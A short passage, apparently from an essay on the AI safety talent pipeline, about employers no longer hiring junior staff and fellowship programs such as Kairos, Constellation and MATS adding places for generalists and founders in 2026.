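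Employers who stop hiring juniors will eventually run out of people to promote. This matters less if AGI arrives soon, because a junior who needs five years to become a good supervisor may not be ready in time.

The programs have started to adjust. Kairos and Constellation planned 15 to 30 places for generalists in summer 2026, and MATS added a track for founders and field-builders that autumn. Kairos and Constellation estimated that the field was still training about seven research fellows for every fellow in another kind of program.
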